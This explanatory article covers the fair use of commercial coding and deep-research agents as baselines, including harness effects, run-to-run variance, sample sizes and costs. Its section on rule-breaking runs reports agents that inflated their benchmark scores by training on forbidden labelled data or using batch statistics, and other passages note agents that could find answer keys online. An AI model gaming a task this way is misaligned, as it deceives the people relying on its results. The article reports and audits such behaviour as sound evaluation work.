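# Commercial AI coding and deep-research agents as research baselines: fair setup, changing versions and reproducibility

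## Commercial agents and what it means to use one as a baseline

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act in steps, use tools and decide when to stop. Several companies sell agents as finished products. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are coding CLIs, which write and repair software from the command line. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and others offer deep-research services, which search the web for minutes at a time and return a report with citations. Researchers who build their own agent often run one of these products on the same tasks and publish both scores. The product is then the baseline, the existing system against which readers judge the new one.

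Researchers choose commercial agents as baselines because people use them. A new coding agent that loses to Claude Code is hard to recommend, even if it beats other agents. But vendors update these products often, keep part of their workings private and eventually withdraw them. Readers need to know what produced a product's score before they can judge whether the comparison was fair or repeat it.

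### One task through each kind of product

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen Code, an open-source coding CLI, handles a programmer's request to fix a bug that makes a test fail. The model first requests a shell command that runs the test, and the output confirms the failure. It then requests the relevant source files, writes an edit and requests another test run, repeating this cycle until every test passes.

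The model only produces text. Separate software, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), runs the tools the model calls, adds each result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for its next step. The harness also writes the model's instructions, manages its context (the text the model receives at each step) and ends the run. Claude Code and Codex CLI both use this kind of loop. Anthropic describes Claude Code's work as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and OpenAI describes the Codex loop as the logic that connects the user, the model and the tools. Much of the design effort goes into details that users never see, such as the strategies for managing context that InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) mentions.

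Now suppose a physiotherapist asks a deep-research service whether vitamin D supplements reduce falls in people over 65. The model turns the question into search queries, and a search tool returns a list of pages. The model opens some of them and uses what it finds to write further queries, perhaps for a trial that a review article cites. After some minutes of searching, it writes its report. The loop resembles the one in the coding CLI, but there are no tests to run on the report, so somebody has to judge whether it is correct and complete. The harness also runs on the vendor's servers, where the physiotherapist can't inspect it, while a coding CLI's harness runs on the programmer's own machine.

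### The layers behind a score

At least seven things shape the score that ends up beside a product's name. The table gives the usual situation for an outside researcher.

| Layer | What it covers | Can the researcher see it? | Can the researcher fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network that produces the text | Usually its name and version; not its weights, if the model is closed | Partly, by requesting a dated version while the vendor still offers it; rarely in a deep-research service |
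| Harness | Instructions, tool handling, context management, stopping rules | Fully in Codex CLI; only from outside in Claude Code; hardly at all in a deep-research service | Yes in a coding CLI, by holding it at one release; no in a deep-research service |
| Configuration | The settings for a run: reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts or answers), tools, permissions | The names of the settings, though not always what they stand for | Mostly in a coding CLI; little in a deep-research service |
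| Endpoint | The hosted service that runs the model and returns its output | No | No, unless the model is open and runs on the researcher's own hardware |
| Search tool | The index, the ranking of results and the page reader | Some of the results, at most | Yes in the researcher's own agent; no in a closed service |
| Budget | Limits on time, steps, tokens (the word fragments by which vendors meter use) or money | Yes in a coding CLI; mainly elapsed time and price in a deep-research service | Mostly in a coding CLI; little in a deep-research service |
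| Grader | The program, model or person that marks the answers | Yes | Yes, although a model used as grader sits behind an endpoint of its own |

Coding CLIs are much easier to keep fixed as baselines than deep-research services. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classes Claude Code as proprietary and Codex CLI as open source, but a researcher can pin either one by choosing a release and preventing updates. This takes deliberate effort. The Qwen Code session that Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced ended with a notice that the software had updated itself. Anthropic also offers a development kit that runs the same loop as Claude Code and lets the researcher set tools, permissions and cost limits in code.

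Configuration and endpoint are harder to establish, even for a careful experimenter. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI lets users choose a level of reasoning effort but does not disclose how many tokens each level allows. It also reports that some providers swap a model's weights behind the same endpoint without notice. A setting may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, tested the open model GPT-OSS 120B through the reseller OpenRouter and found that one host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the reasoning effort correctly. The model performed the same at all three levels.

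Search tools matter most for deep research. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) rate each agent in *AstaBench*, a suite of scientific research tasks, on how open it is and whether it uses the suite's own search tools. OpenAI Deep Research was closed and used entirely custom tools. They argue that when such a service wins, nobody can tell whether it reasons better or merely has a more relevant source of information. They saved the closed services' answers, which lets others reproduce those results but not put new questions to the same system.

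Budgets are hard to equalise because vendors charge less for text that the model has recently processed, and harnesses differ in how much they use this discount. Nadgir and colleagues found that some Codex CLI runs reused text most heavily while CORE-Agent, an academic harness, did not reuse it at all, so a dollar buys different amounts of work in the two. Epoch AI also warns that when a second model grades the answers, the choice of that model can noticeably change the score.

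Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, want every benchmark result to carry a "harness card" that records, among other things, the tool list, context limits, retry rules, step budget and permissions. Some leaderboards already publish part of this information. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, for example, lists the model, harness, effort level and version for each entry, such as Codex 0.145.0 at the "XHigh" setting. Researchers could not fill in most of the card for a deep-research service.

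### Which product to use, and whether a method works

Which layers to hold constant depends on the purpose of the comparison. In an invented example, a university group writes a coding agent called Notebook, whose harness makes the model keep a written list of hypotheses about each bug. With last year's model and a limit of $1 per bug, Notebook fixes 58 bugs out of 100. A commercial coding CLI, with its vendor's recommended settings and newest model, fixes 66 at $3 per bug.

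A company that wants its bugs fixed and can afford $3 should choose the coding CLI. To help a company choose between products, a comparison should run each one the way its maker recommends and report the price next to the score. It should not put last year's model in the coding CLI, because a buyer wouldn't do that.

The group also wants to know whether its method works better than the vendor's. It can't tell from the score of 66, because the newer model or the extra $2 could explain the CLI's whole lead. So the group runs the coding CLI again with last year's model, the same tools and the $1 limit, and the CLI now fixes 51 bugs. Notebook leads by seven bugs on equal terms, although it is still the worse purchase.

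Some of the lead of seven may be run-to-run variation, which is the difference in results when the same agent repeats the same task under the same settings. The two harnesses also differ in far more than a list of hypotheses, so the lead can't be attributed to the list alone. The cleanest way to test the list is to compare Notebook with and without it. The commercial baseline adds a check that Notebook was worth improving in the first place.

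The distinction comes from *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), which separated model evaluation, a scientific question for researchers, from downstream evaluation, which informs a decision about what to buy or build on. The paper used NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, to show how a test made for one purpose misleads readers who use it for the other. NovelQA gives the model all the questions about a novel at once, and in that setup retrieving relevant passages costs half as much as feeding the model the whole book. Real users ask one question at a time, and retrieval then costs less than a twentieth as much as feeding in the whole book, for roughly equal accuracy.

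For agents, Epoch AI similarly recommends using a standard harness to compare models and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what is possible at the frontier. Zhang and colleagues add that people interpret the same score as a measure of the model, of the field's progress and of the deployed agent. They consider only the last interpretation well defined, because the score belongs to a specific combination of harness and model.

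Using the same model on both sides does not always make the method comparison neutral. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that some models are reportedly optimised in training for a particular harness. The coding CLI may therefore have an advantage if Notebook uses the vendor's model, and would lose it if both sides used another company's model. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least four pairings, two models with each of two harnesses, which would show whether Notebook still leads when the model changes. Closed services rarely allow this, so researchers can usually answer only the buyer's question about them.

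### Baselines that are too weak or too strong

A commercial agent is too weak a baseline when researchers give it less than its ordinary users would. They may leave it at default settings, withhold a tool it relies on, install an old version, or spend hardly any time on it. This last problem is easy to miss. Nadgir and colleagues describe how developers who work against a fixed benchmark adjust prompts, time limits and recovery rules as they watch their agent fail. The researchers' agent gets weeks of this tuning, compared with an afternoon for the product. Such tuning usually gives an advantage, though its size varies. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness written for one benchmark beat their general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on scientific code and in 11 of 12 on software bugs.

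The interface used to connect to a model can also lower its performance. Epoch AI reports that the developer MiniMax measured a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and the generic one that many evaluators use. Time limits can also lower scores. In one run by Nadgir and colleagues, Claude Code computed the correct value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the answer was collected, and the run counted as a failure. Raising every setting does not always help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of them. To test a product fairly, researchers need to search for good settings with about as much effort as they put into their own agent.

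A baseline can also be too strong for the purpose. When a study tests a method, a commercial product's newer model or larger budget hides whatever the method contributes. Extra compute alone can raise scores substantially. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier results in which AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, went from near 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. For a buyer, the newer model is part of the product, and the extra compute is acceptable if the price reflects it. Access to the answers is unfair in both cases. An agent with open web access may find the benchmark's answer key online, and its score is then of little use to either a buyer or a researcher.

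### From *AI Agents That Matter* to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Concern about weak baselines predates the current products. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University re-ran three elaborate coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with very simple strategies. One strategy called the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests. A variant called "warming" also raised the randomness of the output with each retry. There was no significant difference in accuracy between warming and the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the three agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. The group knew of no paper proposing a new agent that had tried such retry strategies on HumanEval.

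They also found that some published baseline scores were below the lowest of their own five runs, while many published agent scores were above the highest. Both errors make the new method look better. The models and problems are now old, and the paper said that planning and reflection might help on harder tasks. Its case for reporting cost and trying the cheap alternative first does not depend on those particular models or problems.

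The same group built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to supply the missing infrastructure. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues surveyed nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. HAL's software accepts any agent that exposes a small standard function, runs it on hundreds of virtual machines, and records every model call and its cost. The first release covered 21,730 task attempts, using 9 models on 9 benchmarks, and cost about $40,000. The team shared the logs and used language models to search them for shortcuts and faults. One search found a harness whose instructions included actual test examples, and the team discarded that harness's results.

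HAL's design relied on one harness working about equally well for different models. That assumption failed in December 2025 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks in HAL's standard harness, CORE-Agent, and 78% in a harness using Claude Code that Nicholas Carlini submitted later. Correcting the grading by hand and dropping one impossible task raised the second figure to 95%. A study that used the 42% as its baseline for Opus 4.5 would therefore have greatly understated what the model could do. But the slightly older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, so choosing the vendor's harness would have been wrong for that model.

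Nadgir and colleagues, many of them from the HAL team, followed this up on a corrected set of 39 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 95% of them in Codex CLI and 51% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.6 solved 92% in Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent, although its reasoning settings differed between the two. For Opus 4.5, the earlier gap shrank to three tasks, 35 against 32. Both the tasks and the grading had changed, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that how weak a baseline looks depends partly on the test.

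HAL has kept growing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 attempts in its data, across 54 models and 13 harnesses, with many combinations missing. Few of these involve commercial products. Princeton University's *Claude Code* page shows results for four models on one benchmark, and the costs on its *CORE-Bench Hard* page leave out the discount for reused text. According to the university's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site, the team has also paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability. Researchers who want a current commercial baseline will usually have to run and document it themselves.

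## Identical runs that give different results

Notebook's lead of seven bugs in the example above came from one run of each agent, and so few runs can mislead. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents the same machine-learning task 584 times. They found that repeated runs of one agent differed more than the agents' averages did.

### The flight-delay task

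Each agent received a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The program uses XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and eight facts about each flight, such as the carrier, the route and the departure time. The agent had to edit the program to improve its predictions. Each agent could run 40 experiments of up to two minutes each and use five hours of processor time, and it had no network access except to its model.

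The agent had 100,000 flights from 2005 for training the program and another 100,000 from 2006, with the correct answers, for checking its progress. The researchers scored the agent's final program on a holdout of another million flights from 2006 that no agent saw.

The score was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The agents started from a program that scored 0.7148. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, the AUC can show small differences between two working programs.

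The work had three parts. In the first, six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex CLI, pi, OpenCode, OpenClaw and Hermes) each ran three times on models at six endpoints, for 116 runs including a few on a seventh model. In the second, pi, OpenCode and Hermes each ran 52 times on each of two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. In the third, the same three harnesses each ran 52 times on GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. Claude Code and Codex CLI appear only in the first part.

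### Fifty-two runs of each pairing

The table gives the results of the second part. The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically falls from its pairing's average.

| Pairing | Mean AUC, runs within the rules | Standard deviation of those runs | Runs that broke a rule | Mean AUC, all 52 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0 | 0.7361 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 5 | 0.7427 |
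| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 1 | 0.7417 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0 | 0.7403 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 3 | 0.7459 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 1 | 0.7455 |

Among runs that kept to the rules, the best and worst average scores of the six pairings differ by 0.0095. The median standard deviation within a pairing is 0.0107, so a run's typical distance from its pairing's average is larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings. Nearly all the variation between runs arose while the agents worked. With a million flights in the holdout set, the scoring error is about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002.

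Some of the variation may have come from the endpoints. The researchers fixed the harness versions and model names, but they did not record which build of a model answered each request, and the hosts could change builds or routing at any time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka count this variation as part of what they measured because anyone who uses a hosted model has the same problem.

Many studies run each agent about three times. To test how reliable this is, the researchers took two pairings that used the same model and compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one with the average of every possible set from the other. The pairing with the lower overall average came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss.

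Making a few attempts still helps someone who only wants a good program. The researchers simulated a user who makes three attempts, discards any that break the rules and keeps the one that scores best on the 2006 flights available to the agents. The median selected program scored 0.0081 higher on the hidden holdout than the median single attempt, nearly as large as the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings. A research team that compares the best of three runs of its own agent with one run of a commercial baseline could show a lead of this size without having a better method.

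### Rule-breaking runs at the top of the ranking

Under the task's rules, the agent could use the labelled 2006 flights to check its program and to decide when to stop training, but not as training data. The program also had to score each flight without computing anything from the other flights in the same batch. Counting how many flights in the batch left from the same airport, for instance, would break this rule.

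Ten of the 312 runs broke one of the rules. Five trained on the labelled 2006 flights and scored between 0.7855 and 0.8293. The other five computed features from the batch and scored between 0.7116 and 0.8036. The seven highest scores in the second part came from these ten runs, and the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695.

A leaderboard that kept each agent's best run would put rule-breaking runs at the top. Averages are distorted less, because only ten of the 312 runs broke the rules. The spread between pairings is 0.0098 with those runs and 0.0095 without them. Removing them still changes the order, moving Hermes from the highest average on both models to the second highest. The margins are tiny, but a table sorted by score would still show the change.

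The hidden holdout did not expose these runs, because none of them had read it. Programs trained on the 2006 flights had twice as much data as the rules allowed, half of it from the same year as the holdout, and may really have predicted the holdout flights better. The researchers found the violations by tracing labels and batch statistics through every delivered program and reading each suspicious case. They also tried a simpler screen that flagged any run whose best score on the visible flights exceeded its holdout score by more than 0.03. It would have rejected two legitimate runs and missed two that trained on the labels.

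Researchers therefore need to audit both the commercial agent's runs and their own system's runs. If they audit only one set, the score for the other will still include any points gained by breaking the rules.

### How many runs a comparison needs

An average over several runs is more dependable than a single run. Its standard error is the typical distance between that average and the average that unlimited runs would give, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. For pi on DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, with a standard deviation of 0.0125, the standard error is 0.0017 after 52 runs and 0.0072 after three. The widest gap between two harnesses on that model is 0.0053, so three runs are too few to detect it.

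To plan a comparison, a researcher first chooses how often to accept each kind of mistake. By convention, a test should report a difference that does not exist at most 5 percent of the time, and should detect a real one at least 80 percent of the time. The number of runs each agent needs is then roughly:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or 15.7, rounded up. An observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 percent level. For the test to detect a real gap at least four times in five, that gap must be at least another 0.84 standard errors larger. The factor of 2 accounts for the error in both agents' averages.

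On GLM-5.3, the widest gap between two harnesses was 0.0067. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used a standard deviation of 0.0104, the median for GLM-5.3 Flash. With that value, detecting this gap takes 16 × (0.0104 / 0.0067)², or about 39, runs of each agent. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. On GLM-5.3 Flash, where the widest gap was only 0.0039, the same calculation gives 113 runs of each agent.

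Larger effects need fewer runs to detect. Moving from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3 raised the average by 0.0091, a difference that takes about 21 runs of each model to detect. With roughly 150 runs of each, the gain was 7.1 standard errors above zero. Even so, a researcher who ran each model once would have seen GLM-5.3 Flash do better 28 percent of the time. The upgrade also seemed to help pi more than twice as much as the other two harnesses, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

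The range of 39 to 113 runs is probably too low, because the researchers picked the widest gaps after seeing the data, and chance tends to inflate the widest gaps. They recommend planning around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

The figures also come from a single task, with open-weight models and three harnesses, so they may differ for a vendor's CLI running the vendor's own model. They changed even with flights from another year. On a million flights from 2007, the delivered programs kept a third of their gain over the starting code. The run-to-run standard deviation fell to 0.0060 and the spread between pairings to 0.0021, so runs of the same pairing now varied nearly three times as much as the pairings differed from each other. The paper also makes no claim about benchmarks that try many tasks a few times each, which is how most coding agents get their published scores.

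### Ten runs of SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had already studied a benchmark of that kind in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 reported issues from open-source software projects, and automated tests decide whether the agent has resolved each one. The researchers combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and ran each of the six pairings ten times on all 500 tasks at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 attempts in total. Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words.

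The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview in the harness nano-agent solved between 28.8% and 32.4% of the tasks. Two runs picked at random usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. If a paper reports a two-point gain from a single run of each agent, the gain may be due to chance.

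Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, although in theory it should make a model repeat itself exactly. Rounding errors and the way a server groups requests can still change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a component of Django, a web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens. In the first run, the model then planned to search for the component, looked inside a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

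Because of such accidents, an agent's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. DeepSWE-preview, run in the R2E-Gym harness, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. A fair comparison has to count attempts the same way for both agents.

Bjarnason and colleagues used the sample-size formula and the median standard deviation of 1.5 points to calculate that detecting a five-point gain takes 2 runs of each agent, a two-point gain takes 9, and a one-point gain takes 36. Detecting a one-point gain would take 8 runs for the least variable pairing and 51 for the most variable.

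These counts come from harnesses that keep the whole conversation in the model's context. Many commercial products shorten or summarise it during long tasks, and the study did not test how that affects the variation. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one commercial product, Claude Code, fixed at version 2.1.169 and using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In three runs on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 74.0%, 75.5% and 75.5%. On 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, it solved 55%, 56% and 52%.

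The standard deviations are 0.87 and 2.08 points, but estimates from only three runs have an error of about half their size. Claude Code's scores varied least among the four agents tested on both benchmarks. The study counted a single run of a modified Claude Code as a reliable change from the three original runs only if it differed by at least 1.65 points on the first benchmark and 3.95 on the second.

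Claude Code cost an average of about 55 cents per task on SWE-bench Verified in those runs. At that price, running all 500 tasks 36 times would cost nearly $10,000 for the baseline alone.

### The choice of tasks as a second source of error

Repeating a benchmark shows how much the agent varies on those tasks. It does not show how the score would change with a different set of equally suitable tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. If an agent solves a share p of n independent tasks in one run, the standard error of its pass rate is:

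standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The strongest pairing of model and agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, Devstral-2 in nano-agent, solved 63.5% of 500 tasks on average. The formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, twice the 1.1 points by which its runs varied. Both numbers are right, because the formula covers run-to-run variation and chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, while repeated runs show only run-to-run variation.

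Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the run-to-run part prediction noise and the part from the choice of tasks data noise, and notes that their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. For Devstral-2, the total standard error is 2.2 points and prediction noise is 1.1, so data noise is about 1.9 (the square root of 2.2² − 1.1²). Averaging ten runs would cut prediction noise to 0.35 points but would not change data noise, so the total would fall only to 1.9. With 50 tasks, the number that some daily trackers of coding agents use, a single run at this pass rate would have a standard error of 6.8 points.

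A comparison between two agents can do better, because both can attempt the same tasks. A hard task is usually hard for both, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out when researchers compare the agents task by task. They lose this benefit if they compare only the two overall pass rates. Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks such a paired comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A ÷ K_A + σ²_B ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

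Here δ is the smallest difference the researcher wants to detect, ω² measures how much the agents' relative strength changes from task to task, σ² is each agent's average run-to-run variance on a single task, and K is the number of times each agent attempts every task. More attempts shrink the σ² terms but not ω². In Miller's example, with 198 tasks and plausible values for the rest, increasing the attempts from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited attempts would lower it only to about 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference requires more tasks.

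How much repeated runs help depends on how similar the two agents are. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that run-to-run variation is usually the larger part of the error in a paired comparison. For two versions of one model on SWE-bench Verified, the error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the error from run-to-run variation, so repeated runs removed most of the total error. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for researchers to tell them apart by their overall scores from one attempt. Pairing the results by problem and averaging over repeated attempts reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

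Repeating runs or adding tasks does not correct an error that affects every run in the same direction. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, on machines with different amounts of computing resources, and scores differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and least resources. Running a baseline 36 times on a small machine will give a precise estimate of its performance on that machine, but will not show how it would perform with more resources.

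### The same job at different prices

Costs varied between agents far more than scores did. In the first part of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's work, the flight-delay job cost an average of $0.08 per run with pi and $1.86 with Claude Code. Both agents used DeepSeek V4 Flash through the same Ollama Cloud endpoint.

Most of this gap came from prompt caching, which discounts recently processed text. Caching matters because the models processed about 74 input tokens for every output token in the 312 runs of the second part. The endpoint supplied 97 to 98 percent of pi's input from its cache but only 2 to 11 percent of Claude Code's. With pi's share of cached input, Claude Code's runs would have cost about $0.20 each, so the failed cache made them about nine times as expensive. The rest of the gap came from Claude Code's heavier token use.

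Through the same service, Claude Code had 96 to 97 percent of its input cached on the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On that model, 296 of its 303 requests reused more than half of the prompt, compared with none of 338 on V4 Flash. The researchers did not find the cause. In an earlier technical report, Eishan Lawrence attributed a similar failure to an intermediary service that translated Claude Code's requests into another format, but a general translation fault should have affected both DeepSeek models.

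The dollar amounts are calculated from list prices, since the runs used flat-rate subscriptions. They are also weak evidence of what Claude Code costs with the models its vendor intends for it. But researchers often connect a commercial CLI to another company's model so that the baseline and the system being compared with it use the same model, and a cache failure could then make the baseline look many times more expensive than it needs to be. Three runs were enough to reveal this cache failure because the difference was so large.

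Cost also varied between identical runs. Three runs of Hermes with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the flight-delay job cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Across the 25 pairings with three complete cost records, the most expensive run typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation. In Hu and colleagues' repeated runs of Claude Code, the standard deviation of the average cost per task was 2.4 percent on one benchmark and 8.4 percent on the other.

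Harnesses differ in cost even when caching plays no part. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses with all input charged at the full rate. Each did the same short job on an online code repository, which included applying a supplied change and submitting it for review. Five of them, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, cost 5 to 28 times as much as the two minimal harnesses, pi and Tau. With one small model on the researchers' own hardware, the cost varied 139-fold between harnesses, although the model completed the job in all of them. Most configurations ran only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

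The reported cost figures cover only completed runs. Failed runs used a median of 181,806 input tokens, more than twice the median of 81,510 for completed runs. The average cost of a completed run therefore understates the cost of using an agent that often fails.

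## One model under several harnesses on SWE-bench Pro

An agent's score varies by chance between runs, and changing the harness can also move it. Researchers who quote a published score as their baseline therefore rely on a harness they did not choose. At least four SWE-bench Pro scores circulate for the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

### Four scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained software projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task gives the agent a copy of the project and a specification that states the problem, the requirements and any new interfaces the code must provide. Hidden tests check that the new behaviour works and that existing features still work. Correct solutions often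 require changes to several files.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measured one of the four scores itself, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* quotes another from Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues took the other two from a leaderboard page by Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents.

| Score | Harness | Origin of the figure | Stated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
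| 45.9% | Scale's standard harness | Morph's page, quoted by Zhang and colleagues | Same harness for every model |
| 51.4% | Terminus-2 | CAIS's own runs | 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes per task; project history hidden and GitHub blocked |
| 51.6% | Not named in CAIS's comparison | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS | None |
| 55.4% | Claude Code | Morph's page, quoted by Zhang and colleagues | None |

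Only CAIS describes its runs in detail. Terminus-2 gives the model a command line and no other tools. CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub because an agent could find the finished fix in either place. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise from 45.9% to 55.4% to changes in execution, tools and context, but they do not report the reasoning effort, network access or time limit for either run. Morph has a commercial interest in showing that harnesses matter.

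Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole 9.5-point difference to the harness. But Scale's harness and Terminus-2 are both general-purpose, and their scores differ by 5.5 points. Terminus-2 and Claude Code differ by only 4.0 points, not much more than the difference that chance can produce between two runs of the same agent. Anthropic's figure is within one or two tasks of CAIS's. For the next model, Opus 4.6, CAIS measured 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported.

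Suppose a university group builds its own agent around Opus 4.5 and solves 53% of the tasks. The group could report a lead of 7.1, 1.6 or 1.4 points, or a deficit of 2.4, depending on which published score for the model it uses as the baseline.

### GPT models in Codex CLI and in a plain shell

To validate its set-up, CAIS ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex CLI, all at the "xhigh" effort setting.

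| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI, run by CAIS | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

All three models scored higher in Codex CLI than in a plain shell harness. The gap was about 4 points for GPT-5.4, and CAIS puts it at 25 points for the older GPT-5. A plain shell harness would therefore be a poor substitute for OpenAI's product, especially with the smaller or older models.

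The harness also changed how the models compared. GPT-5.4 beat the nano version by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex CLI, where nano also scored slightly higher than mini. CAIS's results in Codex CLI were 3.0 points below OpenAI's for GPT-5.4 and 3.7 below for mini. Even with the same product and model, a different team's set-up changed the score by nearly as much as switching harnesses did for GPT-5.4.

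### The variance argument

Zhang and colleagues turn cases like these into a general claim. For long tasks and models of similar ability, they argue, the choice of harness often affects the score as much as the choice of model, or more. They write B(M, H) for the score of model M in harness H and define:

HV(M) = the variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, for one model

MV(H) = the variance of B(M, H) across models, in one harness

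The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so its unit is the squared percentage point. Over a full grid of models and harnesses, the total splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = variance between the models' averages + variance between the harnesses' averages + interaction

The interaction is the remaining effect, which arises because a harness helps some models more than others. When it is large, the ranking of the models depends on the harness, so a leaderboard that uses a single harness does not show which model is better in general.

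They expect large harness effects because a model receives only the text its harness passes on and retains nothing else between steps. If an edit fails and the harness does not report the failure clearly, the model continues as though the edit had worked. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but they think it cannot make up for missing feedback.

To test the claim, they picked GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which were within one point of each other on a public coding leaderboard. Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each of three harnesses, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal harness sent the model its whole history and raw error messages. The improved one summarised older steps, explained errors in a fixed format and retried failed tool calls. The full one also checked the work after each step and could return to an earlier state when the model got stuck in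 a loop.

| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5% | 63.5% | 60.5% | 4.22 |
| HV | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

HV averages 18.48 and MV averages 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. When the variance is split three ways, the harnesses' averages account for about 88% of it, the interaction between harness and model for 9%, and the models' averages for 3%. Judging by the logs, the harness probably matters this much because models in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps, lost track of what they had found, or broke a test that used to pass.

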